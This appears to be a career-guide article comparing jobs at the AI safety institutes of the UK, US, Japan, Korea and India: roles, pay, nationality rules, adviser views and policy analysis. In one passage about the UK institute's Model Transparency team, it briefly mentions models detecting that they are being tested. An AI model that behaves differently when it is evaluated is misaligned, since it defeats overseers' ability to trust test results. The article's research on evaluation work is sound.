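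The researcher would try to break the government's own AI systems before they go into use, including chatbots, agents and systems that read documents, detect fraud or recognise faces. The researcher would also measure how often the systems make things up, check whether they treat groups of people differently, and then write reports listing fixes in order of priority. Other duties include advising the teams that build the systems, setting security requirements for suppliers and publishing test sets for others to reuse.

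This job is closer to the daily work of a tester at Korea's AISI than anything IndiaAI advertised in 2026. The main difference is that the researcher tests particular public services, and so has less chance to study what the most capable models can do. The job may still be good preparation for the technical posts that the institute's director is supposed to create.

### Are these mainly policy and standards jobs?

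Four of the 14 roles at the three institutes are mainly technical, counting each team, section or advertised post as one role. Two are among Japan's seven teams (technology and security), and two are among Korea's three sections (evaluation and research). None of India's four posts so far is mainly technical. Japan's Utilization Team does some technical work, running trials of real systems, but it also does a lot of coordination.

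The Japanese guide doesn't give the size of each team, so it doesn't show how many technical jobs there are. Both internships that ETRI advertised at Korea's AISI were technical.

The table compares the skills and duties in the institutes' recruitment documents.

| Where it appears | Skill | Details |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Evaluation | Staff design and run tests in Japan and Korea. In India the managers oversee them and an assistant handles logistics. |
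| All three | Red teaming | Japan's AISI writes guides and tools, Korea's wants experience with attacks, and India's director oversees the work. |
| All three | Policy and guidelines | One Indian post required two years in technology policy. |
| All three | Working with other organisations | Partners include companies, universities and foreign institutes. |
| Japan and Korea | English | Japan's AISI asks for a TOEIC score of 730, and Korea's for English that is good enough for technical discussions. |
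| Japan and Korea | AI research or development | In Japan this applies mainly to the Technology Team. |
| Japan and India | Project management | One Indian post required two years' experience. In Japan it is useful in the strategy and security teams. |
| Japan only | Certification and data quality | These belong to the standards and utilization teams. |
| Korea only | Safety methods from nuclear systems | Korea's AISI also lists other safety-critical fields. |
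| India only | Running grants and competitions | This is one of the general manager's duties. |

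## How do these jobs compare with those at the UK and US institutes?

For most technical researchers, the UK AI Security Institute currently offers more than any of the three Asian institutes. It has about 200 staff, pays up to £145,000, tests several developers' models before release and hires foreigners for technical posts. The US institute, CAISI, has a similar top salary but requires US citizenship, and it has lost two directors since April 2026. The main argument for the smaller Asian institutes is that one person can have more influence there, which is plausible but hard to check.

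### What career advisers say

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people on careers with a large social impact. Its review *AI policy in the US government* recommends this work to people who suit it, mainly because the leading AI companies and key parts of the chip supply chain are under US jurisdiction. The review lists the Commerce Department as a relevant employer because it houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, but doesn't rate CAISI itself.

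80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a junior civil service job as a first step, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. It is more positive about joining with relevant experience from outside government. CAISI's research posts are mostly for people with such experience, so the warning applies less to those posts than to routine administrative jobs.

In an older review of AI governance careers, 80,000 Hours also put the US government first. It named the UK, the EU and China among the other places that might offer useful work, and suggested that almost any significant government role involving AI could take someone quite far. That seems to include a post at Japan's or Korea's AISI, although most of the advice is about the US.

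The UK institute appears on the advisers' job boards. 80,000 Hours' *UK Government, AI Security Institute* showed six open roles in June 2026. That spring, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed UK posts for researchers, software engineers and a security engineer. A listing means the advisers think a job is worth considering, but it isn't a rating.

No adviser appears to have rated the institutes in Japan, Korea or India, which is different from rating them poorly. Advisers who write in English may have had little to assess, because IPA and ETRI recruit mainly in Japanese and Korean, and IndiaAI has advertised few posts.

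### What policy analysts say

Policy analysts assess whether an institute can do its job. Applicants should know their conclusions but not treat them as career advice, because a weak institute can still be a good place to learn.

Korean comparisons with the UK institute mostly favour the UK. Kim Myung-joo, the director of Korea's AISI, told 김 in September 2026 that the UK is ahead of everyone in evaluation technique and that Korea is trying to catch up. The UK institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 and has built up methods and data that a newer institute lacks. It also has priority access to £1.5 billion worth of national computing facilities. The Korean institute has five servers, which the office of lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon thinks are too few to test the largest models properly.

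김 adds that the UK institute is part of the government, while Korea's has less independence inside ETRI. According to the same article, Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, told the BBC that the UK was well placed to lead on international safety standards, partly because the US might accept British standards more readily than EU rules. Microsoft signed research agreements with both the UK and US institutes in May, so Smith isn't neutral.

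Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. The Financial Times has reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, so even the best-placed institute can lose access when a developer changes its mind. Funding is less of a worry, since the government promised the institute another £120 million in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

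CAISI is much less settled. By October 2026 it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its job adverts date from before the change. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safe particular AI systems are, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in August Congress began asking why.

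Officials at CAISI now report informally to a White House office. Critics told ABC News that the White House or the industry's interests could influence CAISI's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

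The centre also lacks a firm legal basis. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that no statute authorises it and that its funding is inadequate. A House of Representatives committee approved a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Korea's institute already has a statutory basis under the AI Basic Act.

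*Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) found opinion in India divided over a safety institute four months before the government announced one. Supporters thought an institute on India's own terms would help other developing countries take part in setting global norms, and would give the government testing skills it lacked. Sceptics in industry and government feared another layer of regulation in a field that already involved many ministries. Some suspected that India was considering an institute only because Western countries wanted one.

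Chaudhuri, then director of the think tank Carnegie India, argued that India didn't need to copy anyone. He imagined a centre at a leading technology university or an incubator, with links to groups working on different uses of AI. It would offer laboratories and cheap computing power to people working on farming, water or health, and engineers from Kenya or Germany could come to work there. Regulation would stay with the ministries.

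India's hub-and-spoke design also relies on universities and other partners, but there is no sign yet of an international laboratory.

Two opinion pieces from autumn 2026 mainly argue that India should act quickly. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) calls on the government to shape AI safety in a way that emerging economies could follow. The October piece that urged India to get an institute warns that if India waits, other countries will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. This is a good argument for India to hire soon, but it doesn't show whether the institute will be able to make good use of an applicant's skills.

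### Staff, pay and eligibility

The table compares the five institutes. The UK and US staff numbers and all the budgets in won come from 김's September report, which draws largely on figures from Lee's office. A dash marks a missing figure, though some of these may be public.

| | UK | US | Japan | Korea | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 200, over 100 of them technical (Sept 2026) | 34, with plans for 80 (Sept 2026) | 31 (Apr 2026), with a target of 60 by Mar 2027 | 6 technical testers (Sept 2026); total unknown | — |
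| Budget (as of Sept 2026) | About 122 billion won | About 23 billion won; $10 million in a Nov 2026 report | Over 80 billion won, including a supplementary budget | 8.9 billion won | — |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 a year (research post, May 2026) | $120,579 to $195,200 a year (research post, Dec 2025) | 9 to 20.55 million yen a year (senior specialists, Mar 2026) | 2.34 million won a month (interns, summer 2026); staff pay unknown | — |
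| Access to frontier models | Before release, if the developer agrees (Nov 2026) | Voluntary agreements, including one with Microsoft (May 2026) | Has tested released models; third-party evaluation planned (2026) | Foreign models after release, some Korean systems before (Nov 2026) | Not in its mandate (May 2025) |
| Power over companies | None (2026) | None; companies cooperate voluntarily (Nov 2026) | None of its own (Mar 2026) | None, though it has a basis in law (Nov 2026) | None (May 2025) |
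| Nationality | Almost any for technical posts (Nov 2026) | US citizens only (research post, Dec 2025) | No rule in the guide (Dec 2025) | Foreign interns needed a work visa (2026); staff rule unknown | No rule in the January 2026 advert |

Lee's office puts the US budget at about a fifth of the UK's, while ABC News puts it at about an eighth. Japan's institute now has about as many staff as CAISI and, on either figure, much more money. But part of that money comes from a supplementary budget and may not be there every year.

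The UK salary is for a post on the Model Transparency team, which studies whether evaluations can be trusted, for example when a model detects that it is being tested. The figure comes from a summary that Effective Altruism's board generated with AI, so applicants should check it against the advert. At the October exchange rate, the range is about $87,000 to $195,000. The top is almost the same as in NIST (2025), an advert for a research scientist at CAISI, but the bottom is much lower.

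According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, technical pay consists of a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension. On a total of £100,000, for example, the pension contribution would be about £17,400 a year if the base salary were £60,000 and about £23,200 if it were £80,000. Candidates comparing offers may therefore want to ask how much of the total is base salary.

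None of these institutes is likely to match what AI companies pay. The America First Policy Institute puts the top US federal salary at around $250,000, which it calls a fraction of what private employers offer.

The UK institute hires people of almost all nationalities for technical posts and sponsors visas. Its other posts follow the civil service nationality rules, which Commonwealth citizens meet. An Indian policy analyst could therefore qualify, but a Japanese or Korean one would need another route, such as permanent residence in the UK. The institute mentions visa sponsorship only for technical roles.

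Security vetting is a further obstacle for applicants from abroad. The UK's two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every post needs vetting, but the UK institute's *Expression of Interest* for its cyber team states a strong preference for people eligible for the lowest level. An engineer in Seoul or Bengaluru can therefore apply but may be at a disadvantage to someone already living in London.

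US eligibility rules are much stricter. The 2025 research post required citizenship. A 2026 advert by NIST for a cyber specialist at CAISI also required a current top-secret clearance, which most Americans don't have. That appointment can be extended to a maximum of four years. New staff may have to serve a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. The US jobs therefore don't guarantee long-term security either, though IndiaAI's one month's notice is harsher.

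Foreign researchers may also be able to work with CAISI through guest researcher arrangements. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions these as well as federal jobs, but anyone interested would have to ask whether non-citizens can be guest researchers.

### The case for a larger institute

Only the UK institute is large. CAISI, the US institute, has about as many people as Japan's AISI. The advantages of working at a larger institute therefore apply mostly to jobs at the UK institute in London.

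A new researcher at the UK institute can specialise because it has over 100 technical staff. It has advertised separate posts in chemical and biological risk, model transparency and the risks of agents. In Korea six people do all the technical testing, so each probably has to cover several of these subjects, with fewer experts nearby to learn from. UK staff can also work on unreleased models. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister said British researchers were testing systems including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

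Testing a model before release is more likely to affect the release than testing it afterwards. A tester who finds a weakness before release can report it while it is still easy for the developer to fix, but one who finds it later can only warn people already using the model.

However, access depends on the developers, as the report about Anthropic shows. The institute's well-known scientists may also leave. Its careers page quotes Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal on what makes it a good place to work, but describes both as former staff. Jobs there may also be hard to find at times. The careers page showed no open technical roles on 23 November 2026, though it may have been out of date, so the individual listings are worth checking too.

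I would not count CAISI's size against it if the planned growth to 80 people happens.

For a US citizen, the more serious concern is whether CAISI will resume publishing, because researchers who can't publish find it harder to show their work to later employers.

### The case for a smaller one

The main arguments for working at a smaller institute are that it gets fewer qualified applicants, gives staff influence early, and is open to people whom the US excludes.

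The claim about applicants is the hardest to check, because the institutes don't appear to publish how many people apply. Japan's AISI needs people who know AI and can also draft documents in Japanese, which must limit the number of qualified applicants. But there are also few openings, and ETRI's two internships in the summer of 2026 could have been very competitive even if only a few dozen students applied.

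Early influence is a stronger reason to join one of the smaller institutes. One more tester would enlarge Korea's technical team by a sixth, but the UK's by less than 1%. The director of India's AISI is supposed to decide what the institute does and hire its researchers, and nobody joining the UK institute now could have that much say over its design. Smaller institutes can also gain influence through standards. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean AI reliability company ThinkforBL, compares safety standards to the blood pressure threshold for starting treatment, which doctors settled on through long clinical experience. He argues in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026) that Korea would have more influence abroad if it tried out international standards in real companies and public services and reported what didn't work.

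Influence within an institute matters less if the institute can do little. A tester at the Korean institute may help choose the tests but lack the computing power to run them or access to an unreleased model. Rank matters too, since assistant managers at India's institute will have much less say than the director. The UK institute tells applicants that talented staff will "own important problems early", so people at a large institute may not have to wait for responsibility. Candidates could check this recruitment promise by asking recent joiners what they have led.

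Nationality is a reason to choose an Asian institute over the US one, but a much weaker reason to choose it over the UK one, which sponsors visas for technical staff. It matters most for people who want policy work and don't meet the UK civil service's nationality rules. Even they may not qualify for a job at an Asian institute, because most posts in Japan and Korea probably require the local language.

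### Korea as a tester for the US and China

Korea's AISI could become much more important if it tested models on behalf of other countries. Suppose the US and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI accidents, as the US proposed in September 2026. Each side would want to check what the other told it, but neither would readily let its rival examine its best models. A third country, such as Korea, could test the models and report to both sides.

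Kim told 김 that Korea would step forward if such a need arose. He called the idea a hope and a premature scenario, because Korea would first need frontier AI technology and better evaluation skills. He thinks AI might eventually come under an international control system like the one for nuclear weapons.

Korea's institute is too small for the job, and Kim told 김 in November that it still had to secure pre-release access to developers' models. China might not see a US military ally as neutral. The Korean government is also paying for Korean frontier models, so American and Chinese developers might worry about showing their systems to a competitor's government. Kim thinks a good tester needs frontier technology of its own, which would make this problem harder to avoid.

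A joint system run by several institutes is more realistic, since it would spread the work and wouldn't require everyone to trust Korea alone. Kim told British officials in August that Korea would take an active part in one. In September, OpenAI proposed a similar system, in which the existing network of institutes would share results and agree on common criteria. Staff at Korea's AISI would then work regularly with UK testers and could gain some of the experience they now lack, without having to move to London.
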